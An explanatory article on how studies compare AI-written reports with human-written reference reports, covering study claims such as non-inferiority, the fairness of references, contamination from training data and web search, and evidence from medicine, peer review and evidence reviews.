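# Comparing AI-generated reports with human-written reference reports: study design, quality criteria and rater evidence

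## What does it mean to compare an AI report with a human-written one?

Researchers often test how well an AI system does analytical work by comparing it with a professional. They take a question that a human analyst has answered in a written report (the reference report), have the system write its own report on the same question (the AI report), and ask people, called raters, to judge both according to the study's instructions. Many of these studies come from medicine, where the reports are discharge summaries or X-ray reports; others cover fields such as investment research.

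The question has become a practical one. Research agents, which are AI systems that find sources and write reports from them, now do in minutes work that used to take hours, according to *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025). In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), but Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described a report with no human involvement. Mistakes in such documents can have large consequences. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relayed a CNN account that the US nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a flawed, AI-assisted intelligence report.

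### Reports and short answers

Some questions can be graded against an answer key. Fan and colleagues give the example of BrowseComp and HotpotQA, two collections of test questions that require a system to find a specific fact, often in several steps. Policy questions, such as whether a country should subsidise its battery makers for the next ten years, cannot be graded this way. A useful response has to find evidence on costs, trade and jobs, decide how far to trust it, and reach a conclusion, and two competent analysts may reach different ones.

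Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports*, define a report as a text that tries to meet a stated information need by finding relevant documents in a collection, conveying what they contain and citing them. They add that the definition suits reports that inform an analyst better than reports that produce new analysis. The battery report produces new analysis. A report for policy or intelligence work, then, gathers evidence and also reaches judgments from it.

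Raters can directly check whether a figure is correct or a cited source supports a sentence, because these questions have a ground truth, meaning an independently established correct answer. A report's judgments usually have no ground truth when the raters read them, so the raters have to assess the report's quality instead. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) lists several aspects of quality, namely factual support, coverage of the evidence, citations, the handling of contradictions, the calibration of uncertainty and coherence, and concludes that long reports rarely allow a single reliable check. Each of these aspects is called a criterion, and a rubric is a written set of criteria with descriptions of what earns each score. Several of these criteria bear on analytic quality, which is how well a report reasons from evidence to judgments, as distinct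 from how well it reads.

### Three jobs for a "reference"

Writers on this subject use the word "reference" for documents that serve quite different purposes, and a reader who misses the difference will misread the results.

A human-written reference can be the report that the AI report has to match or beat, but it is not an answer key, because professionals can disagree about the quality of a report written by other professionals. In February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced the retraction or substantive revision of 19 of its intelligence products for failing tradecraft standards, the profession's written rules for sound analysis. In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, Stabile (2026) examined one of the withdrawn assessments and argued that its analysis was strong.

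A reference report can also be a document that the rater sees while scoring. Rating is reference-based if the rater judges the AI report against a visible reference report, and reference-free otherwise. The same distinction applies to an AI judge, an AI model that scores or compares reports in place of a rater. Fan and colleagues contrast their own method, which scores each report directly, with DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that scores each report by comparing it with a predefined reference report. When Meituan's developers tested their research agent LongCat-DeepResearch on benchmarks of this sort, they used the reference reports only for scoring and did not include them in the agent's instructions, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026).

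In other studies, the writer gets help. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) matched AI reports on listed companies with reports by professional equity analysts at two firms. The researchers had an AI model extract detailed rubrics from the professional reports, then put those rubrics into the writing system's instructions so that its reports would mirror the professionals' structure. They did this because it produced more comprehensive reports in preliminary trials and because they considered it the fairer comparison. The results therefore describe a system given a template drawn from the reports it was compared with, rather than one given only the question. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, AI helped the human writers: junior radiologists received AI reports "as references" and edited them, while colleagues drafted alone. The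 assisted reports scored higher, 4.36 against 4.12, but both sets had human authors, so the result doesn't show how the AI reports would have scored by themselves.

It is safest to use "reference report" only for the human-written report that the AI report is compared with, and to state separately who sees it. The term does not cover the source packet, which is the fixed set of documents or data that a report should be based on.

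### Four claims a study might make

"As good as a human report" can stand for several claims, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

| Claim about the AI report | What the study must collect | What would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It is better | Preferences between the two reports, or scores for both | A lead for the AI report that chance would rarely produce |
| It is non-inferior | The same, plus a margin fixed in advance | Even the least favourable plausible difference lies within the margin |
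| It is acceptable for use | A verdict on each report alone, against a stated standard | Enough AI reports pass |
| It resembles the human report | A measure of overlap in content, or guesses about who wrote which | High overlap, or guesses no better than chance |

The obvious way to test which of two reports on the same question is better is a pairwise comparison, in which a rater chooses between them. The wording of the rater's question matters a good deal. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, twenty physicians preferred the radiologists' reports in 74% of 200 evaluations, yet in 81% they judged the AI's simplified versions better suited to patients. A study therefore has to settle in advance for whom the report is supposed to be better. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *CompareDR* that a preference does not establish that either report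 meets the essential requirements of the task. In another of their examples, two reports on Japan's elderly consumer market may both do what the task asked. One offers long-term estimates and tests how sensitive they are, while the other examines groups of consumers and business opportunities. If both meet the requirements, the choice depends on which contribution the rater finds more useful.

Non-inferiority means that the AI report is worse than the human-written one by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Clinical researchers test for it when a new treatment is cheaper or easier than the standard one and only has to be nearly as effective. Axelsson (2025) explains in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* that an ordinary significance test cannot establish non-inferiority, since a study may find no significant difference simply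 because it was too small to detect one.

Suppose raters score reports from 1 to 5, the non-inferiority margin is half a point, and the analysts' reports average 0.2 points higher. If the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, runs from −0.05 to 0.45, the AI reports are non-inferior, because even a 0.45-point lead for the analysts is within the margin. With fewer ratings, the interval might run from −0.3 to 0.7, and the result would be inconclusive. An ordinary test would find "no significant difference" in both cases. With many more ratings, the interval might narrow to between 0.1 and 0.3, and the AI reports would be measurably worse but still non-inferior. Axelsson adds that the standard must be credible to begin with, since coming close to a poor one means little, however much data the study has.

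A report is acceptable if it meets a set standard. In *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis*, readers judged reports on heart angiograms one at a time, without knowing who or what had written each one. They rated the AI reports clinically usable in 76% of evaluations and the operators' own reports in 88%. A study of acceptability does not need to include human reports, but including them here showed that they also failed the standard in about one in eight evaluations.

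AI and human reports can receive equal quality scores even when raters trust the AI reports less. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes how, in April 2025, eight blinded clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital scored 292 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a physician and one by an AI system. The total scores did not differ, with a median of 14 out of 15 for both. Yet the two clinicians reviewing each summary both trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI version in only 85.3%. The AI summaries were less complete but more concise, and these differences offset each other in the total score. This may explain the gap in trust, since a clinician deciding whether to rely on a summary may well mind a missing diagnosis more than an extra paragraph.

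Resemblance is the weakest of the four as evidence of quality, though it is often the easiest to measure. Automatic measures such as ROUGE count the words and word sequences that a text shares with a human-written model. Mayfield and colleagues object that ROUGE handles invented content poorly and does not account for citations. They also mention an older finding that summaries by different human authors differed markedly, so low overlap need not count against a report. Other studies test whether experts can tell AI and human reports apart. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, found that this outcome was used alongside acceptance and quality ratings. However, a rater may be unable to tell two reports apart because both are sound or because both contain the same mistake.

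Calling an AI tool "non-inferior" to humans does not always make clear what was compared. Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, tested whether three AI tools were non-inferior to human analysts at finding themes in a focus-group transcript. One tool met the margin of half a point on a five-point scale, but the scale measured agreement with themes drawn up by an expert panel. The result therefore shows that this tool came nearly as close to the panel's themes as the analysts did. An original reading that the panel had missed would have counted against the tool or analyst that offered it.

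### Questions, writers and raters as samples

A finding about 40 questions and three analysts is of little use unless it also holds for other questions and other analysts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on generalizability theory, describes the general problem as how far a score from one set of conditions carries over to other conditions that the researcher would have accepted equally. In work on automated essay scoring, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its tasks and raters as samples from larger sets of possible tasks and raters. In a comparison of reports, the human writers are also a sample of possible writers.

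Hill and colleagues' data show how much the choice of human writer matters. In a second task, two analysts and the three AI tools applied a fixed list of codes to the transcript, and the researchers measured agreement with the panel by Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The analysts scored 0.25 and 0.42, and the AI tools scored 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. If the study had used only one analyst, the tools would all have scored higher or all have scored lower than the human, depending on which analyst it used. The confidence intervals overlap, however, so the gap between the analysts may be partly due to chance. Although each analysis involved 1,240 yes-or-no decisions, all of them concern a single transcript of a two-hour conversation among the same few people.

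Results can also vary with the questions or cases chosen. The systematic review of medical reports cites a study of chest X-rays in which at least half the raters found the AI report equivalent or preferable to the clinician's in 77.7% of cases from one dataset and 56.1% from another. Testing on the first dataset alone would have given a much more favorable result. The review also cautions that the 8,580 ratings per group in another X-ray study were repeated readings of reports or cases and should not be treated as 8,580 independent cases.

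Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different raters judge the same reports. A common measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the reports. It is usually between 0 and 1, and when it is low, a different panel of raters might have chosen a different winner.

The AI system is the exception in most studies. The generalizability tutorial advises researchers to treat AI models as a sample if they want conclusions about competent models in general, and as fixed if they plan to use a specific set. The tutorial is about models that rate texts, but its advice applies equally to models that write them. A test of one system supports conclusions about that version of the system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials that give people access to AI,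 similarly recommends that researchers state the population, task, setting and AI implementation for which a finding should hold, and treat a single study as evidence about one configuration.

### The running example

Consider a study of 40 policy questions, including the one about battery subsidies. Each question has one reference report by an analyst and one AI report, and all the AI reports come from the same version of the same system. Three raters judge each pair of reports, which gives 120 judgments, or ten for each of the study's twelve raters. In the sample that Fan and colleagues collected in 2025, the commercial system with the longest reports, out of four, averaged about 9,200 tokens (the word fragments in which AI models process text) per report, or nearly 7,000 words. If the analysts' reports and the AI reports were both that long, each rater would have to read twenty reports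 totaling about 140,000 words.

The study is meant to test whether the AI reports are as good as the analysts', so its main claim is non-inferiority. If the claim holds, it applies to this system on similar policy questions, compared with similar analysts and judged by similar raters. For generalizing to new questions, the sample size is the 40 questions, not the 120 judgments. A third rater on the battery pair makes the verdict on that pair more reliable but adds very little evidence about how the reports would compare on a new question. Because each question has only one analyst report and one AI report, the study also can't distinguish a hard question from an analyst's bad week or show how much a second AI attempt would have differed.

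A good deal is still undecided:

- who the analysts are, how much time they had, and whether their reports are worth matching;
- whether both writers work from the same source packet, and whether the AI system may see examples of the analysts' work;
- whether a rater reads both reports in a pair or judges the AI report without seeing the other;
- which criteria go into the rubric, and how much analytic quality weighs against readability;
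- whether the raters should be subject experts or the officials who would use the reports, and what training they need;
- whether they score each report or pick a winner, and whether blinding can work if the style of a report suggests its author;
- how wide the margin should be, and whether 40 questions and 12 raters are enough to test it;
- what a rater should do with a judgment that nobody can yet check;
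- whether an AI judge could take over some of those 140,000 words.

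## What makes a human-written report a fair reference?

The choice of human can decide whether an AI system comes out ahead, as with Hill and colleagues' two analysts. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared human and AI peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. All three AI models outscored the lowest-rated human reviewer on every criterion. Against each paper's top-rated human, only GPT-5.2 scored higher, by 60.0% to 48.2% on a composite of the criteria, and the other two models were statistically indistinguishable from the human.

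A reference report is fair if it represents the human work that the study's claim is about. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) relays journal editor Paul Bloom's view that the interesting comparison for AI peer review is with the available alternative, a tired and unpaid median reviewer. Hurried reviews are the right reference for that comparison. To show that AI matches experts at their best, a study needs reviewers who had the time and a reason to do well.

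### Poor references in research on news summaries

Researchers long tested summarization systems on two large collections, CNN/DM and XSUM, whose reference summaries came from the news sites. CNN/DM used the bullet points that ran with CNN and Daily Mail articles, and XSUM used the bolded opening lines of BBC articles. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, asked online raters to score these references alongside AI summaries. The raters found the XSUM references faithful to the article only 37% of the time, compared with 97% for Instruct Davinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. This may be partly because XSUM removes the opening lines from the article, so any detail that appears only there looks invented.

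Anyone who took those references as the human standard would have concluded that AI had left people far behind. Zhang and colleagues therefore commissioned new ones. They hired six freelancers with experience of writing blog posts, product descriptions or similar texts, and selected them through a trial on five articles. The fee was $4 per article, for a task that took 12 to 15 minutes in a pilot. The writers had to produce about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. Instruct Davinci kept overshooting its word limits, so the researchers asked it for 25 words in order to get 50. Online raters then scored a random sample of the new summaries:

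| Summaries | Faithfulness (0 to 1) | Coherence (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

Most of the AI's lead disappeared against the freelancers' summaries. In a blinded comparison of 100 pairs, raters as a group preferred the freelancers' summaries and the AI's equally often, although some individual raters favored one and some the other. ROUGE, an automatic measure, also agreed with the raters much better when the freelancers' summaries were the references. With the original BBC references, systems with higher ROUGE scores tended to get slightly lower faithfulness scores from raters.

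Freelancers whose background was mostly in marketing copy wrote the new references, for a fee that works out at $16 to $20 an hour. The result therefore shows that the AI matched competent freelancers, but it might not have matched a newspaper's own editors.

### What to check before using a report

Zhang and colleagues dealt with skill, pay and length. Longer reports raise further problems, and each of them has a fairly simple check.

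| What can tilt the comparison | Check |
|---|---|
| The writer's expertise | Record each writer's field and experience, and have an outside expert score a sample of the reports before the comparison starts |
| Hours | Have writers log their time, and compare it with what such a report normally takes |
| Pay and incentive | State the fee and whether good work brings anything more, such as another commission |
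| Editing | Keep the draft as well as the edited version, and record who changed what |
| Reader and length | Give both writers the same brief, and repeat the analysis on pairs of similar length |
| Date | Set the same cut-off date for both writers' evidence |
| Training data | Compare the report's publication date with the end of the model's training data, and compare results for older and newer reports |
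| The web | Search the AI system's record of retrieved pages for the reference report and for passages from it |
| Help from AI | Ask the human writers what they used, or choose reports older than the tools |

Outsiders can seldom make these checks from what researchers publish. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports on 101 benchmarks for AI models that work with images and text. Of these, 49 included a human baseline, a measurement of how people do on the same test, and only one stated how much time the people had. Time can change the result a good deal, as when clinicians write notes for a study without the pressure of a busy ward. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of people in the human baseline, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and how the human test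 differed from the AI's. A study of reports could publish the same details about its analysts.

Human-written and AI-generated reports can differ greatly in length, which is easy to check. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), GPT-5's reviews of papers submitted to the AI conference ICLR averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for the human reviews. For papers in *Nature Communications*, the averages were 1,306 and 550. A rater who prefers the longer review may be rewarding it for points that the human reviewer also noticed but left out as minor.

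An old reference report is at a disadvantage if the AI system can use newer evidence. An analyst who wrote about battery subsidies in 2023 could not have cited prices from 2026, and a rater may mistake their absence for weak research.

Contamination means that the AI system has had access to the reference report, either in its training data or on the web during the test. The system can then borrow the analyst's evidence and judgments, so a score equal to the reference report's would partly reflect the analyst's own work. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes how an agent's web searches can return pages that give away the answer. Earlier researchers looked for such leaks by checking whether the addresses of retrieved pages belonged to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many test collections. A match does not prove that the agent saw an answer, because questions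 and answers may be stored in different places.

*Agent2World* (2025) searched everything its agent had retrieved for any run of ten tokens that also appeared in the reference solution, and found none on any of three benchmarks. The solutions were computer code, and copied code tends to match the original exactly. An AI report can restate an analyst's argument in new words, so somebody also has to read the retrieved pages and look for the reference report or a summary of it.

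### Claude against well-paid peer reviewers

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, deliberately chose strong references. They work at Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, which developed rapidPeer, a service that gives academics feedback on papers before journal submission. Their data cover every eligible submission to rapidPeer from 2019 to 2026. These comprise 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews, as ten manuscripts had two reviews each.

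Experts in the field choose the reviewers from other universities. The service pays the reviewers well and tells them that good work will probably bring further opportunities. They must read the whole manuscript and write at least a page and a half of advice. Of the 74 manuscript authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high, and former journal editors told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen. Many of the reviews predate ChatGPT, so AI cannot have written those.

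Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the matched condition, it received the anonymized manuscript and the human reviewers' instructions, but no tools. In the tuned condition, it had a purpose-built prompt and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review. Even the matched condition was not quite equal, because human reviewers could also consult supplementary files. The AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared each pair of reviews twice, once in each order, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times (Dolan, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, 2026).

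EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the AI review won all 132 pairs that had a winner, and that GPT-5.5's choice in the other two pairs changed with the order of the reviews. It also points out that one of the paper's figures appears to show 134 wins out of 134.

The Chinese outlet 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026) reports results for seven areas. The AI won every comparison on weaknesses, methods and sources, 99% on figures and tables, and 92% each on theory, framing and communication. Its overall scores averaged 8.7 out of 10, against 6.0 for the human reviews. The gap was especially wide for figures and tables (7.57 against 2.95), which many human reviewers did not mention, and for sources (9.55 against 4.73). Without web search, the AI won only 62% of the comparisons on sources. The date of the human reviews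 may matter here, since a system that searches the web in 2026 can find literature that did not exist when a reviewer wrote in 2019.

King and Worthington also asked three former editors of leading journals to judge ten randomly selected pairs each, without knowing who or what had written the reviews. The editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, but they had not read the manuscripts, so they could hardly tell whether a criticism was true. To check this, a separate audit used an AI model to compare individual claims in the matched AI reviews and the human reviews with the manuscripts. The model counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. It found errors in 57 of 1,039 checks on the AI reviews (5.5%) and in 152 of 956 checks on the human reviews (15.9%). By this count, 37.1% of the AI reviews and 64.2% of the human reviews contained at least one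 error. People rechecked 90 of the model's verdicts and disagreed with three, all of which had wrongly found errors in AI reviews. The web-searching version cited 651 publications with a standard identifier, and all of them exist.

A result this lopsided could have other explanations, and the two researchers tested many of them. The last check below comes from Dolan, and the others come from 新智元.

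| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reviews won by being longer | Use only the 44 pairs of similar length | The AI won all 44 |
| GPT-5.5 likes AI prose | Have Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in an AI style, with the same arguments | No human review won, and their average score went from 5.93 to 5.87 |
| Some human reviews were mediocre | Use only the top-scoring 40% of human reviews | No human review won |
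| Claude had seen the published papers in training | Compare its scores, without web search, on submissions up to 2022 and from 2025–2026 | 8.2 and 8.1 |
| The result depends on one writer and one judge | Let Claude and GPT swap roles, in 416 comparisons | AI reviews won more than 90% under either judge |
| GPT-5.5 had not read the manuscript | Give it the manuscript | It preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs |

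The third check makes weak references an unlikely explanation for the result. The fourth makes it less likely that the model benefited from seeing the published papers in training, because it should then have done better on the older manuscripts. The fourth check doesn't rule out that the web-searching version found some of those papers online.

King directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, which is a conflict of interest. The evidence that rapidPeer's reviews are exceptional comes largely from the service's own survey and from editors whom the two researchers consulted informally. The researchers disclosed the conflict and said that the findings did not favor the service. That seems right, since the findings suggest that authors could get better advice from Claude.

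Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, also objects that almost all the manuscripts were quantitative, that an AI model generated the dimensions for comparing the reviews, and that the editors may not have been experts in the manuscripts' subjects. The editors' choices are at least independent of GPT-5.5, though they cover only ten pairs. King and Worthington say that they did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers, and that more evidence is needed to extend the result beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences. The study is therefore strong evidence about written advice to authors, but writing a policy report is a different task, because the writer has to build a case from evidence rather than criticize someone else's.

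### How far two humans differ

A gap between an AI report and a reference report is hard to interpret without a human-versus-human baseline, which is the gap between two people's reports on the same question. That baseline gap can be large. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Kim and colleagues recount that one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. In their own data, a single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a human reviewer had made, slightly more than the 25.8% that a second human reviewer raised.

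The UK's Behavioural Insights Team had no such baseline when it compared two evidence reviews on how the spread of technology affects growth and productivity. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that two junior researchers with similar jobs and about two years' experience each worked separately in early 2024, using the same briefing, search terms, selection rules and template. One worked without AI. The other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two AI tools for finding papers, then checked and edited the results, so the second review was a joint effort rather than an AI report.

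The AI-assisted researcher finished a first draft in 63.5 hours, compared with 99.5 for the other researcher. The government departments that had commissioned the work thought the human-only draft was stronger, and the AI-assisted draft needed 27 hours of revision, compared with 18.25 for the human-only one. In total, the AI-assisted review took 90.5 hours and the human-only review took 117.75. After revision, the two reviews were similar in quality. A comparison of the first drafts would have shown a clear human advantage, so it matters whether a reference report has been edited.

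The two reviews shared only four references. Another 16 appeared only in the human-only review and 18 only in the AI-assisted one. Even so, four of the six mechanisms each review identified were similar, as were two of the three conclusions.

Egan and colleagues attribute the small overlap in references partly to the search tools and partly to the two researchers' own judgments about which papers mattered. Only one researcher worked on each review, so the data cannot separate these causes. The data also cannot show how much of the 27 hours saved was due to AI, because one researcher may work faster than the other. A second human-only review would have shown whether four shared references is normal for two people with the same briefing. The study also needed more topics, because AI tools may help more with some literatures than with others. Egan and colleagues call their exercise a case study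 and say that its results do not generalize.

### The reference reports in the running example

The study of 40 policy questions commissions new reports from analysts and keeps them unpublished until the raters have finished. Collecting existing reports would be cheap, but the AI system might have seen them, and their authors wrote for different readers at different times. The study also avoids questions on which its analysts have already published, since the AI system could find that work instead.

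Eight analysts write the reference reports, all with at least five years' experience in the relevant policy area and no connection to the study team. Two senior analysts, who will not be raters, select them by scoring samples of their earlier work. The analysts have 40 hours for each report, are paid their usual rate and are offered further commissions for good work. They and the AI system receive the same brief, which specifies the reader (an official who has to make the decision), a length of about 7,000 words and a cut-off date for evidence. Each writer's access to other material is decided separately.

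A senior colleague edits each analyst's report within the 40 hours, because officials normally receive edited reports. Nobody edits the AI reports, since a human editor would turn them into joint work. This makes the test harder for the AI system, but it fits the claim that the system alone can match what officials get now. The study keeps the analysts' first drafts in case anyone wants to measure the effect of editing.

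The analysts agree to work without AI and keep a record of their searches. A promise alone would be weak protection. In a 2026 experiment at the AI conference ICML, 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers who had been told not to use AI admitted using it anyway, according to 新智元.

Each analyst writes reports on five questions, which covers all 40, and then writes one more report on a colleague's question. Eight questions, including the one about battery subsidies, therefore have two human reports. A random draw decides which of the two is the reference report, so that nobody can pick the better one. The 48 reports take 1,920 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person. Three raters judge each pair of human reports, which adds 24 judgments, or two per rater.

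Suppose the two analysts' reports on the same question differ by an average of 0.7 points, in either direction. A 0.7-point gap between the AI report and the reference report on battery subsidies would be unremarkable, because another analyst's report could differ from the reference by as much. An average deficit of 0.7 points across all 40 questions would still be serious, because differences between individual analysts largely cancel out over that many questions, while a consistent weakness in the AI reports does not.

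## What changes when the writer or the rater is given a reference document?

Giving a writer a reference report or other material changes the report itself, whereas giving the same material to a rater changes only how the rater judges it. If a study does both at once, researchers can't tell which one changed the scores.

### What the writer works from

A good AI-written report on battery subsidies would be evidence of something different under each of the five conditions in which the system could write it.

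| The writer receives | What a good report is evidence of | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | Recall of what the system learned in training | Training may have included the reference report |
| The question and a source packet | Synthesis: choosing, weighing and combining evidence | Whoever chose the documents has done part of the work |
| The open web, with the reference report blocked | Search and synthesis together | Copies or summaries of the reference report may slip through |
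| Example reports on other questions | Command of the house style | Examples may also teach the system which topics to cover |
| The reference report itself | Skill at improving a text, or mere copying | Much of the credit may belong to the original writer |

To learn where a report's quality comes from, researchers compare two conditions that differ in a single respect. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* includes such a comparison for web search. Alibaba's research agent Tongyi DeepResearch correctly answered 72.5% of the questions in MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions, with search off and 87.3% with it on. Some of that gain came from copying answers found online. The answers to nearly a quarter of the questions were on the web, and when the agent opened a page containing both the question and its answer, it was right 97.5% of the time. Across six collections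 of medical questions, the researchers estimate that such leaks raised scores by up to 4%, so search seems to have brought gains beyond copying.

When the writer is given the sources, the test no longer measures how well it searches. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSynth-Eval*, built 96 tasks from published survey papers, mostly in computer science, by turning each survey into a request for a report. They gave AI models the works in the survey's bibliography, mainly as summaries because the full texts often exceeded a million words. An AI judge then checked each report against about 200 items taken from the original survey. A correct item earned a point, a missing one earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. GPT-5.2 scored 28.3% when it wrote the report in one pass and 33.3% when it planned first and reread important papers in full before writing each part. With the second method,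 about 95% of the items it mentioned were correct, so it lost most of its marks by leaving items out.

The original surveys scored 96.1%, but every item on the list came from the survey itself, so this is not a typical human score. The researchers use it to check that their AI judge works. Another expert writing a survey from the same bibliography would also leave out many of those 200 items, and the benchmark has no second survey to show how many. The gap of more than 60 points therefore probably overstates how far GPT-5.2 trailed a typical expert. Because competent authors organize the same literature in different ways, the researchers told the models which categories and tables to use, which dealt with part of this problem.

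A packet made from the reference report's own bibliography gives the AI system a considerable advantage, because it contains the results of the human author's search. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), which has AI systems search the live web and write up research, found that the best systems organized their text well compared with human-written examples, but missed key facts and found a less complete set of notable sources than the human experts. It is fairer if a third person assembles the packet before anyone writes and includes some documents that turn out to be useless.

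When AI agents can search the open web, a study has to keep them from finding the reference report. *BioStudyBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on recent biomedical studies, blocks the original paper's identifiers and publisher addresses for each task, limits literature searches to work from before a cut-off date, and turns off general web search. The software rechecks every date because databases often fill in January 1 when they don't know the day and month. In 17,429 tool calls, none of the 8,071 records returned had a date after the cut-off. When *DeepSynth-Eval* tested commercial research agents, it gave them a list of permitted addresses and told them to ignore anything later than the survey. An instruction is weaker protection than a technical block, since the agent can still read a page it was told to ignore.

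Example reports on other questions show the system how long a report should be, how to arrange it and how confident to sound, without revealing any conclusions on the question being studied. The rubrics in *Deep FinResearch Bench* revealed more, because they came from professional reports on the same companies. Even examples on other questions can teach more than style. If they all compare each policy with doing nothing, the system may learn to do that too, which would improve its analysis.

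Researchers sometimes change several of these things at once. King and Worthington changed both the prompt and web search in their tuned condition, so we can't attribute the gain to either one alone.

### Writing from somebody else's answer

In the last condition in the table, the writer has an existing answer to the same question. Researchers have tested this mainly in medicine and with the roles reversed, so that a doctor works from an AI model's answer. The best-known case is OpenAI's HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations released in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,000 criteria for assessing the responses. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did the scoring, and its scores matched doctors' judgments about as often as doctors' judgments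 matched each other.

Some doctors wrote responses without help, and others edited responses from AI models. The unaided doctors scored lowest. Doctors who edited responses from September 2024 models improved them. By April 2025, unedited responses from the newer models GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors' responses.

Comparing answers that doctors edited from an AI draft with answers written unaided shows what a doctor gains from having the draft, but most of that gain may simply be the draft's own quality. Comparing the edited answers with the drafts themselves shows what the doctor adds. Doctors did add something to the 2024 models' drafts, but a finding like that can go out of date within months.

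OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally write chat-style responses to medical questions, so the format may favor AI. Lack of time or web access is a less likely explanation for the doctors' low scores. On a later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, compared with 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. About a third of the benchmark's examples came from doctors trying to find weaknesses in the models, which should have made the test harder for AI.

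A smaller study shows more clearly how much of an assisted text comes from the draft. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. The surgeons wrote some answers from scratch, edited GPT-4o's drafts for others, and told GPT-4o how to revise its drafts for the rest. Every question went to three surgeons, one for each method. Two colleagues then rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them, and gave both kinds of assisted answer higher marks for accuracy, completeness and safety than the answers written from scratch.

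When editing GPT-4o's drafts, the surgeons changed only 34 of the 144, so more than three quarters of the "edited" answers were unaltered GPT-4o text. The answers they wrote from scratch averaged 90 characters, compared with 335 for the edited ones, and took the unpaid surgeons less than a minute each. Asked whether a patient could take blood pressure medicine on the day of surgery, one surgeon wrote only that the patient should follow the doctor's instructions. The difference in ratings therefore reflects effort and length as well as medical knowledge. Nobody rated the unedited drafts as a separate group, so we can't tell whether the surgeons improved them.

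The surgeons' comments show anchoring, where a first version pulls a person's later judgment toward it. GPT-4o's draft advised waiting one week after surgery before washing hair. One surgeon would have said two weeks but left the draft unchanged because it was "not completely wrong".

Two other medical studies also evaluated the AI's work alone, which scored lowest in one and highest in the other. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of texts about end-of-life care. An estimated 85.4% of ratings for AI drafts revised by physicians were 4 or higher, compared with 64.6% for texts by physicians alone and 53.3% for AI alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. The median score was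 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

The difference in tasks may explain the contrast. The first group revised a complete text, while Goh's physicians had to decide what to ask GPT-4 and which of its suggestions to believe. Goh and colleagues proposed that some physicians stuck to their first diagnosis or wrote poor prompts, but they did not test either explanation.

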